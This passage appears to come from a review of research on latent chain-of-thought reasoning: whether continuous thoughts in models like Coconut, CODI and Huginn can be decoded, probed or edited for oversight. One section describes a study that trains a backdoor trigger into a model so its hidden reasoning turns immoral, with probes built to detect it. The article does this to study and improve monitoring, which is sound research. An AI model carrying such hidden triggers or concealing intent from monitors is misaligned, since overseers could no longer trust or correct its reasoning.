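On problems with seven and nine steps, the results match those from the arithmetic task. The last intermediate state stays readable only if the tables merge states. Patching on two- and three-step problems also showed the same pattern, with the intermediate states in the latent positions and the last operation going straight to the answer marker.

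The five-step row complicates the explanation. If erasure let the model skip early steps, the problems with the most erasure should have the shortest trace, but they kept the full one. Liang and Pan suggest that the model works through every step when the task is easy enough, and that when the task gets too hard, it falls back on late values if earlier information has been erased and otherwise fails. This fits the results, but they have no measure of difficulty that would predict when the model stops working through every step.

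The lookup tables also suggest why modulus 41 fails so early. When no table merges states, the lookup task preserves information just as multiplication modulo 41 does, yet its trace remains readable with four steps. But eight tables with 50 entries each contain only 400 facts to learn, while multiplication modulo 41 has 1,640 combinations of multiplier and running value. Readability probably depends on how well the model has learned each step, as well as on how many steps there are and how much information they erase.

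### How written solutions make thoughts readable

On the 31-step task, Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's training objective. The last intermediate value was still readable after they removed the term that aligns the latent mode with the written mode, but not after they also stopped training the written mode.

The readable value therefore seems to come from training the model to write out the steps, which also affects the latent mode because the two modes share weights. Shen and colleagues had seen something similar in CODI on word problems, where the thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful when a separate model wrote the steps. Liang and Pan do not report accuracies for these ablated models, so the value may have disappeared partly because the models were worse at the task.

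Both results fit the hypothesis that latent thoughts are readable because the model was trained on human-readable solutions. So does Aswal and colleagues' finding that every GPT-2 model trained on worked solutions had readable intermediate values at its extra positions, while the pretrained model had almost none. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learned latent reasoning another way might represent its steps in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

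One of Liang and Pan's baselines is evidence against a strict version of this claim. They trained a three-layer model to give answers with neither written nor latent steps, and on five-step problems the whole sequence of intermediate values was readable as the model processed the list. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, for example, the 5 obtained from 6 and 9 would appear at the position of the 4. The sequence disappeared in a five-layer version, so the result was fragile. The model may have learned these values from shorter lists. If it was trained on lists of every length, as CODI was, then 5 was also the correct answer to the list 6, 9. Readable steps may therefore need some training signal that contains the intermediate values, but not necessarily a written solution.

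### Training a decoder for each thought

If legibility comes from written steps, a more direct approach is to tie each thought to one of them. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, did this by adding a second language model, the decoder, during training. The decoder receives one latent thought and nothing else about the problem, and has to write out the corresponding step. If *h*ₖ is the thought and *y*ₖ,ᵢ is token *i* of step *k*, the added loss is

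$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\log p_{\text{dec}}\big(y_{k,i}\mid h_k,\;y_{k,<i}\big).$$

The loss is small when the decoder gives each correct token a high probability. The training signal from this loss passes back through the decoder into the thought, so the main model learns to encode the step there. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, one thought would have to contain enough information for the decoder to write 10 × 3 = 30. The main model runs without the decoder after training, but a researcher can keep the decoder to print the steps.

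Wei and colleagues developed the method because Coconut sometimes collapsed as they added latent steps. In one failed run with five latent steps, accuracy fell to 12.5%. The average distance between its thoughts was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run of the same length, so the thoughts had become nearly identical. They had also moved away from the region that the vocabulary's vectors occupy. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also warns, more generally, that latent states may encode noise or drift away from the meanings a model learned in pretraining.

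The failed model's thoughts still decoded mostly to numbers, but they had lost almost all information about operators such as plus and minus. An overseer who looked only for numbers might not notice the failure. Wei and colleagues also say that successful models represent the operators, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that projection rarely detected operators in their models.

The added supervision usually improved accuracy on arithmetic word problems. On GPT-2, Coconut rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of a model that writes its steps. CODI gained 0.6 points on GPT-2, 3.4 on the one-billion-parameter Llama and 3.0 on the eight-billion-parameter version. On that largest model it reached 64.1%, compared with 71.7% for written steps. So making each thought predict a readable step doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on problems that come with good written solutions.

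The decoder's output is still not a verified account of the model's reasoning. Its input is a single thought, so specific numbers in its text must come from that thought or from chance. But the decoder was trained only on correct reference steps, and Wei and colleagues illustrate its readings with individual examples without testing whether its text reflects the model's mistakes. The main model may also reach its answer without using the content the decoder reads.

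### Whether stronger supervision makes thoughts matter

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models depend on their thoughts under different kinds of training. It classifies Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because their training doesn't specify what each thought should contain. It classifies SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. CoLaR trains each thought to match the average of several consecutive token vectors from a written solution.

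After the model finished its latent reasoning, researchers added a random noise vector more than 100 times as long as a normal thought vector to the latent representation, then let the model answer. For comparison, they did the same to the last token of a written chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the noise was added. SIM-CoT here means CODI with the added decoder.

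| Method | Arithmetic, Llama | ProsQA, Llama | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written steps | 61.7 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

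Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, meaning correct answers that don't rely on latent reasoning. The arithmetic results on Llama support this, since Coconut and CODI kept about half of their accuracy under noise, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR kept less than a fifth. On GPT-2, the methods don't divide this way, since Coconut lost the largest share of its accuracy and CODI the smallest. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT behaved much like CODI, so training thoughts to match written steps did not make the model rely on those thoughts for this task.

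CoLaR needed its latent thoughts for every task. With no latent steps, it scored close to zero on arithmetic and about 50% on ProsQA, which is chance level. But it was also by far the least accurate method on arithmetic, so dependence on latent thoughts is not a sign of good reasoning.

The written-step row is a poor benchmark. ProsQA offers two options, so a model that could no longer reason should still score around 50% by guessing. A score near zero means that the noise stopped it from producing valid answers. The same problem affects a modified version of Coconut that Cui and colleagues designed to remove the ProsQA shortcut. It kept training on examples from earlier stages, where it learned to predict only the next step instead of the whole remaining solution. Noise reduced its accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. That is a far larger effect than on ordinary Coconut, but a score that low can't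 show that the model had begun to reason step by step.

When Cui and colleagues gave an ordinary Coconut model fewer thoughts than usual on arithmetic, it often jumped to an answer instead of writing out the remaining steps, although earlier training stages had taught it to write them. They suggest that later stages overwrite the match between thoughts and written steps. Mixing examples from earlier stages back into training restored the written steps. It also raised GPT-2's accuracy with only latent thoughts from 34.1% to 41.1%.

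They then used this improved Coconut to test how many continuations a thought allows. After one latent step, the model wrote out the rest of the solution 100 times, with some randomness. These solutions gave 28.4 different answers on average, compared with 9.3 when the model had written the first step as text. At least one of the 100 answers was correct on 82.3% of problems after the latent step, compared with 62.2% after the written one. But the most common answer was correct about equally often, on 44.2% of problems after the latent step and 44.1% after the written one. After five latent steps, the average number of different answers had fallen to 15.8.

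Cui and colleagues interpret this as a search that holds several possibilities and prunes them too early. The variety could equally come from ordinary uncertainty, because a thought that represents a step less precisely than text would also lead to more varied answers. Cui and colleagues also propose a trade-off in which stronger supervision makes thoughts less able to hold alternatives. On GPT-2, CoLaR's samples contained only 3.2 different answers, which fits this proposal. On Llama they contained 7.6, more than CODI's 6.4, so the trade-off may not be general.

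### Latent reasoning without worked solutions

All these continuous-thought models learned from written steps or from something derived from those steps. A model that learned to use latent thoughts without either would better test the inheritance hypothesis, but such models are hard to find. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without written steps, it did worse on arithmetic than a model that answered immediately, so there was little successful reasoning to read.

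Reinforcement learning might provide such a test, because it can reward good answers without prescribing the steps. Kshirsagar's chess model is not a clean example, since it learned from written explanations before reinforcement learning began. Its thoughts were also almost the same for every board, and the reward didn't change that. If the content of the thoughts barely affects the answer, rewarding the answer puts little pressure on the model to make them more informative, whether readable or not.

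Pretraining offers a closer approximation. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does its extra computation in hidden vectors. It was trained from scratch on 800 billion tokens, with a method that needs no specialised training data. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) points out that nothing in this training indicates what a good latent thought would be, which leaves open whether the model learns to reason or memorises answers. Huginn is not a clean test either, because a training text that large almost certainly includes worked problems. It also differs from Coconut and CODI in architecture.

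### Looping layers instead of adding positions

Huginn loops some of its layers at each existing position before producing a token, instead of adding latent positions. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls this vertical reasoning, as opposed to horizontal reasoning, which adds positions. One advantage is lower memory use, since the model doesn't have to store anything for extra positions. Press reports attributed this kind of design to OpenAI's Astra.

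In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for readable steps in Huginn, a model with two opening layers, four layers that it loops through, and two closing layers. With 16 loops, a vector goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. The researchers decoded the vector after each layer with ordinary vocabulary projection and with what they call the coda lens, which runs the vector through the two closing layers before projecting it.

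The two methods gave very different results. After the fourth looped layer on an arithmetic problem, ordinary projection produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same vector. After the first looped layer, ordinary projection produced mostly digits, and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher who tried only one method at one layer could have concluded either that the model was working with numbers or that its latent reasoning was gibberish.

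Lu and colleagues then chose the layer that suited each method best and tracked the intermediate value and the final answer through the loops. In 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If the model works in steps, the 6 should rise toward the top of the decoded list before the 7. Instead, both values rose quickly in the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. In most examples they swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model revises its answer using the intermediate value, but the researchers leave this open.

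This is limited evidence against step-by-step reasoning. Huginn answered only 19% of these simple problems correctly when it had to give the answer immediately. After Lu and colleagues removed the problems it got wrong and those involving numbers with more than one digit, 67 of about 2,000 remained. A model could have memorised many of those and so needed no intermediate step. Lu and colleagues also decoded only the last position in the text. Huginn loops at every position, so it could compute the 6 while reading the 3 and retrieve it later through attention. Liang and Pan's answer-only model did something like this, with intermediate values that became readable at the positions of its inputs.

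More loops helped Huginn little on grade-school word problems. Without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. When it could write its steps, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under more lenient scoring. The model may have done too little successful latent reasoning for any method to find. Lu and colleagues do not rule out latent reasoning in a form their tools missed.

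Findings about particular latent positions, such as the alternation between numbers and punctuation in CODI, don't transfer directly to a model that adds no positions, but the warnings about method still apply. A vector can look meaningless under one decoder and clear under another, and a missing trace doesn't show that the model computed nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching as the next step. In Huginn, this would mean copying vectors at each loop and each position in the question, including the 3 in 2 × 3 + 1, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

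## Learning from latent thoughts without translating them

An overseer deciding whether to release an answer may need only a warning that something is wrong with the reasoning behind it. This is a more modest goal than translation, since a warning can be a single number. Some researchers have trained detectors to produce such warnings from latent thoughts. Others have measured how the thoughts change from one step to the next, or edited them to improve the answer. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A detector can work without anyone knowing why, and an edit can raise a model's average accuracy without giving the overseer any information about a particular answer.

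### A detector for misaligned reasoning

Testing a detector requires examples of latent reasoning known to be bad, which are hard to identify when nobody can read the reasoning. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, created such examples by training a Coconut version of GPT-2 Small to reason badly whenever a particular token appeared in the input.

The model chooses how a person acts in everyday social situations. Ramjee took 12,000 short scenarios from an existing dataset, each with a moral and an immoral action. GPT-4o then wrote five moral and five immoral reasoning steps for each scenario. The immoral steps include thoughts of deceiving or harming someone, but they can still end in the moral action.

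The training data uses two new tokens, an arming token and a release token. When the input contains the arming token alone, the model trains on immoral reasoning that ends in a moral action. When it contains both tokens, the action is immoral too. The release token alone changes nothing. Latent thoughts then replace the written steps in stages, as in ordinary Coconut training, here with two thoughts per step. The last column gives the share of actions on 1,000 new scenarios that GPT-4o judged moral.

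| Tokens in the input | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | moral | moral | 94.2 |
| Arming | immoral | moral | 91.7 |
| Release | moral | moral | 93.8 |
| Both | immoral | immoral | 12.4 |

With only the arming token, the model behaves almost as well as it does with neither, so an overseer who saw only its actions would have little reason for concern. Ramjee's detector is a probe that looks at one thought *h* and calculates

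$$p(\text{armed}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where σ turns any number into a probability and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Each of the six latent positions has its own probe. The probes learned to tell inputs with both tokens from inputs with only the release token. Ramjee then tested them on a different pair, inputs with only the arming token and inputs with neither. Because the model nearly always acts morally in both of those conditions, a probe that had only learned to predict the action would fail.

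| Thought | Accuracy on the pair used for training (%) | Accuracy on the new pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans the immoral action in its early thoughts and suppresses the plan in later ones, so monitors should concentrate on the early thoughts.

The probe may have learned the simpler task of detecting a trace of the arming token. In both pairs, that token is present on one side and absent on the other, so such a probe would transfer just as well. The trace would probably be clearest in thought 1, which the model produces right after reading the input. To separate the two explanations, Ramjee could have trained the model with another token that changed something harmless and checked whether the probe also raised an alarm for it. The paper doesn't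 report such a test.

The falling accuracy doesn't show that the model suppresses a plan either. On the training pair, the two conditions lead to different actions, and by thought 6 the probe may rely mostly on signs of the coming action. Those signs don't help on the new pair, where both conditions lead to the same action. A probe trained on the new pair might still separate the conditions clearly at thought 6.

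The immoral actions also may not depend on the latent thoughts, because the model can attend directly to both input tokens when it produces its answer. Ramjee detected a difference in the thoughts but did not intervene on them. Swapping the thoughts between armed and unarmed runs, while leaving the tokens in place, would test whether the thoughts carry the bad intention.

The experiment therefore supports using a simple probe to find more runs of a known kind in new scenarios, without translating any thoughts, but only when developers can produce labelled examples. An accuracy of 89.4% would still be too low for routine screening. If one run in 1,000 were armed and the probe were equally accurate on armed and unarmed runs, it would flag about 107 of every 1,000 runs, and only about one of those would be armed. Ramjee also acknowledges that misaligned reasoning that arose without a planted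 token might look quite different.

### Finding the directions that matter

Ramjee's probe needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to find. Aswal and colleagues' gradient method needs only problems with known answers, because it looks for the directions in a thought to which the answer is most sensitive. They used these directions in their experiments with amplified thoughts.

For each problem, they calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought. The loss measures the model's error on the correct answer, and the gradient lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each entry of the thought. They stack the gradients from many problems and use singular value decomposition to find the directions the gradients share. They keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length.

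Suppose a thought had only three entries and two problems gave the gradients (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first direction accounts for 90% of the total (9 of 10), so the method would also keep the second. It would discard the third, because changing that entry has no effect on the loss.

On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions did far more damage than removing random ones, but amplifying either kind changed a similar share of answers, possibly because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts the calculation. The method also missed some of the thoughts' influence in perturbed Coconut. Removing the thoughts lowers that model's accuracy on ProsQA somewhat, but the gradients aren't concentrated in a few directions.

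To see how the thoughts evolve, the researchers then trained a linear map and a small neural network to predict each thought from the ones before it, and compared both with copying the previous thought. On ProsQA, copying did about as well as either for Coconut, CODI and pause-as-thought, so their thoughts barely changed from step to step. These three GPT-2 models also answer about as well without their thoughts. Copying failed for perturbed Coconut, which does slightly worse without its thoughts.

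On arithmetic, copying failed for both versions of Coconut and for CODI, and the small network made the best predictions. Copying still worked for pause-as-thought, which fits the steady rate of readable numbers across that model's positions.

Even where whole thoughts barely changed, the part along the sensitive directions did evolve in a way that the network could predict. To find out whether the directions themselves change, Aswal and colleagues compared those of neighbouring thoughts:

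$$s_t=\text{mean}\big(\sigma(B_t^{\top}B_{t+1})^2\big).$$

The columns of *B*ₜ are the sensitive directions at thought *t*, and σ here means the singular values of the product. The score is 1 if both thoughts have the same sensitive directions and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. It was high on ProsQA, again except in perturbed Coconut, and lower on arithmetic, where CODI's directions changed a lot between steps. A monitor for CODI might therefore need separate directions for each thought, much as Ramjee used a separate probe for each.

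Change in the latent thoughts from step to step could thus give an overseer an easy-to-measure hint about which models use their thoughts. The evidence comes from only four GPT-2 models on two tasks, with each model trained separately for each task. It also doesn't show what the influential directions represent.

### Thoughts as a path through space

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treat a run's six thoughts as points on a path and measure the path's shape. They studied GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on 8,792 grade-school word problems, with and without the extra decoder training of SIM-CoT. If *d*ₜ = *h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ is the move from one thought to the next, their two main measures of how the moves relate are

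$$C_t=\cos(d_t,d_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda_t=\log\frac{|d_t|}{|d_{t-1}|}.$$

The first, direction consistency, is 1 if the path continues straight ahead and −1 if it reverses. The second is positive when the moves get longer and negative when they get shorter. Moves of length 10, 5 and 20 would give −0.69 and then 1.39. The researchers also measure the arc length, which is the total length of all the moves, and how far the path shifts when they add noise to the input.

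CODI's moves became shorter at every step, while Coconut's suddenly lengthened partway through. Duraipandian and colleagues describe CODI as a stable system that settles toward a fixed region and Coconut as an unstable one that explores several lines of reasoning. With SIM-CoT's supervision, the sudden lengthening in Coconut disappeared and CODI's moves shrank faster.

The measurements don't establish those descriptions. The moves could lengthen as the model explores alternatives, or as it passes from one stage of a single calculation to another. Six thoughts are too few to show where a process would settle. The researchers call λ a stand-in for Lyapunov sensitivity, which measures whether paths from two nearby starting points drift apart, but they calculate λ from a single path. They say that linking it to reasoning would require causal tests.

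Six unrelated random vectors would have a direction consistency of around −0.5, because each move away from an unusual point tends to lead back toward the average. CODI's values were also mostly negative, which suggests that its path keeps turning back. The study doesn't compare the thoughts with shuffled or random ones, so we can't tell how much of this turning back is beyond what chance would produce.

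The shape would be most useful to an overseer if it separated right answers from wrong ones, but in two-dimensional plots, the average paths for correct and incorrect answers nearly overlap. The main directions of variation mostly reflect a thought's position in the sequence. The study's findings on arc length conflict. Its discussion associates shorter paths with correct answers in CODI, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models.

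Sensitivity to noise looks more promising. In the SIM-CoT versions of both models, paths that led to wrong answers shifted more than paths that led to right ones at two of the three noise levels. Like a missing trace in forward chaining, a larger shift might warn of an error, and measuring it wouldn't require decoding any numbers. Duraipandian and colleagues don't report how accurately these shifts would classify individual answers.

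### Improving answers by editing thoughts

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps and that early thoughts act as "causal hubs". They use these ideas to edit thoughts while the model runs. Their models have three billion or eight billion parameters, more than most in this literature, and they trained each with both Coconut and CODI.

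One edit nudges the last two thoughts toward the prediction of a linear map, which was trained to turn latent thoughts into the hidden vectors of matching written steps. A second turns thought 2 toward the final thought from a similar training problem, and a third moves it in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. A fourth pulls hidden vectors toward the input vectors of the tokens they resemble. The last moves the thoughts to lower their "energy", as computed by a small network trained to give each vector along the path a lower energy than the one before.

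The table gives accuracy in percent on the standard grade-school problems for the two larger models.

| Edit | Coconut, Qwen | CODI, Qwen | Coconut, Llama | CODI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 60.7 |
| Toward written steps | 51.9 | 63.5 | 46.2 | 62.2 |
| Toward a similar problem | 51.6 | 62.5 | 46.2 | 61.3 |
| Toward the correct answer | 52.2 | 62.9 | 46.4 | 61.1 |
| Toward token vectors | 51.0 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 61.6 |
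| Toward lower energy | 51.4 | 62.6 | 45.4 | 61.9 |

Across every model and dataset, including harder arithmetic and commonsense questions, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. On the 1,319 standard test problems, that would be about 5 to 24 more correct answers. Any one gain this small could be noise, but the edited version did better in all 120 comparisons, which would be surprising if the edits did nothing.

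Some of the gains may be inflated. Chang and colleagues chose the strength of each edit by trying several on Coconut with Qwen, and the accuracies they report for that search are identical to the final results for that model. They used the same strengths for the other models, so this doesn't directly affect those results. A more serious concern is that the paper defines the edit toward the correct answer using that answer's likelihood, but doesn't explain what replaces the correct answer when the model faces a new problem.

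Even reliable gains wouldn't confirm the theory behind the edits, because five edits based on different ideas helped by similar amounts. The edit toward written steps did about as well as the edits to thought 2, although it changes the last thoughts rather than the early ones. Chang and colleagues also omit a basic control, an edit of the same size in a random direction, so the gains might come from slightly changing the thoughts in any direction.

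The causal experiments suggest that the thoughts play a modest role. Removing all six thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%, so keeping the first prevented few of those changes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also complicates the idea of early hubs. It finds that the output can indicate a likely answer early, while the internal vectors stabilize around one only later.

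Editing thought 2 changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the edit, more than twice as many as removing every thought. As with the amplified thoughts of Aswal and colleagues, this doesn't show that the model normally relies on the thought. Replacing all the thoughts with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of these transplants pushed the model toward the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written steps. They don't define this measure exactly, and since 97.5% of answers stayed the same, it is weak evidence that the thoughts contain a transferable plan.

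The evidence for faithful compression has similar gaps. The linear map brought thoughts much closer in direction to the written steps, but it could have done this partly by learning what an average step looks like. The energy score fell at every step in 99% of runs, but the researchers trained it to fall. It could do so by reflecting a thought's position in the sequence, which the path study found is prominent in the thoughts.

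A stronger test of understanding would be to predict the specific answer an edit should produce, as in the experiment that swapped intermediate values in CODI's team problem. A small rise in average accuracy has many more possible explanations.

### A readable coordinate system

The gradient method finds influential directions but doesn't name them. The Jacobian lens attaches a word to each direction, so it can describe a vector as a short list of weighted words rather than translating it into a sentence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed the lens for ordinary language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

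The lens measures how a small change to a vector in layer ℓ would, on average, change the model's top vectors at that position and later ones:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The fraction, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much each entry of the top vector changes when each entry of the lower one changes. The average is over pairs of positions *t* ≤ *t*′ in about a thousand ordinary texts. The lens then applies the model's usual normalisation and output layer. Ordinary vocabulary projection leaves out *J*, which in effect assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. Because of the averaging, the lens is meant to identify words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than the vector's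 effect in one context.

Neuronpedia illustrates the idea by asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight", even if it never writes "spider". The lens is meant to find such unwritten steps. Gurnee and colleagues also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, so the lens could suggest what a detector should look for.

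They use the name J-space for the vectors that can be built from a few of these word directions. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked Claude's J-space, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. This experiment gives causal evidence about the space as a whole in ordinary models. The lens's readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form the lens covers only concepts that fit in one token.

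Applying the lens to Coconut or CODI isn't straightforward. In an ordinary model, changing the top-layer vector at one position affects only the word predicted there, so at that layer the lens gives the same ranking as vocabulary projection. Because latent thoughts are top-layer vectors, a lens fitted to ordinary text would add nothing to what vocabulary projection already shows about them. It could help with lower layers at the latent positions, where a value may appear before it reaches the top. A lens fitted to latent runs might also capture the effects a thought has when it is fed back into the model.

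Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, use the J-space to build a new kind of loop instead of reading an existing one. They add eight positions after the prompt of a 36-layer Qwen model. At layer 28, they approximate the vector *h* at each of these positions by a weighted sum of word directions, choosing the weights *a* that minimise

$$\tfrac12|h-Da|^2+\lambda_1\sum_v a_v+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}|a|^2,\qquad a_v\ge 0.$$

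The columns of *D* are the word directions for that layer. The first term favours an accurate approximation, the second favours short lists of words, and the third keeps the solution stable when directions overlap. Applying the same weights to the word directions of layer 12 then gives the vectors for the next cycle. The model repeats layers 13 to 28 until the weights stop changing much, normally for at most eight cycles, and then answers.

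The version without extra training for this loop averaged 47.9% on eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming, and training the added components raised the average to 50.2%. Coconut averaged 45.0%, CODI 46.5%, and Coconut with SIM-CoT's supervision 47.5%. Limiting the loop to word directions therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

This design has an advantage over Coconut and CODI for oversight. The stored vectors for the prompt stay the same, so everything passed from one cycle to the next is in the list of weights. But the model still computes with unrestricted vectors inside each cycle, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the words describe what the weights represent in the model. They test accuracy, not whether a person could use the list to explain or predict an answer.

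Aswal and colleagues object more generally that a direction can be readable without affecting behaviour. They cite an experiment in which the lens suggested that a model was following a particular strategy, but interventions on those directions didn't support this. A direction that makes a word more likely on average across ordinary texts may not affect the particular answer an overseer is checking. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the invited reviewer hopes to use the lens in audits of Google's Gemini models and expects it to be useful largely for generating hypotheses.

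Aswal and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by checking whether a few J-space words can describe the directions that influence an answer. In the team problem, one could look for "16" among the influential directions at latent position 5, swap its weight with that of "20", and check whether the answer changes from 24 to 28.
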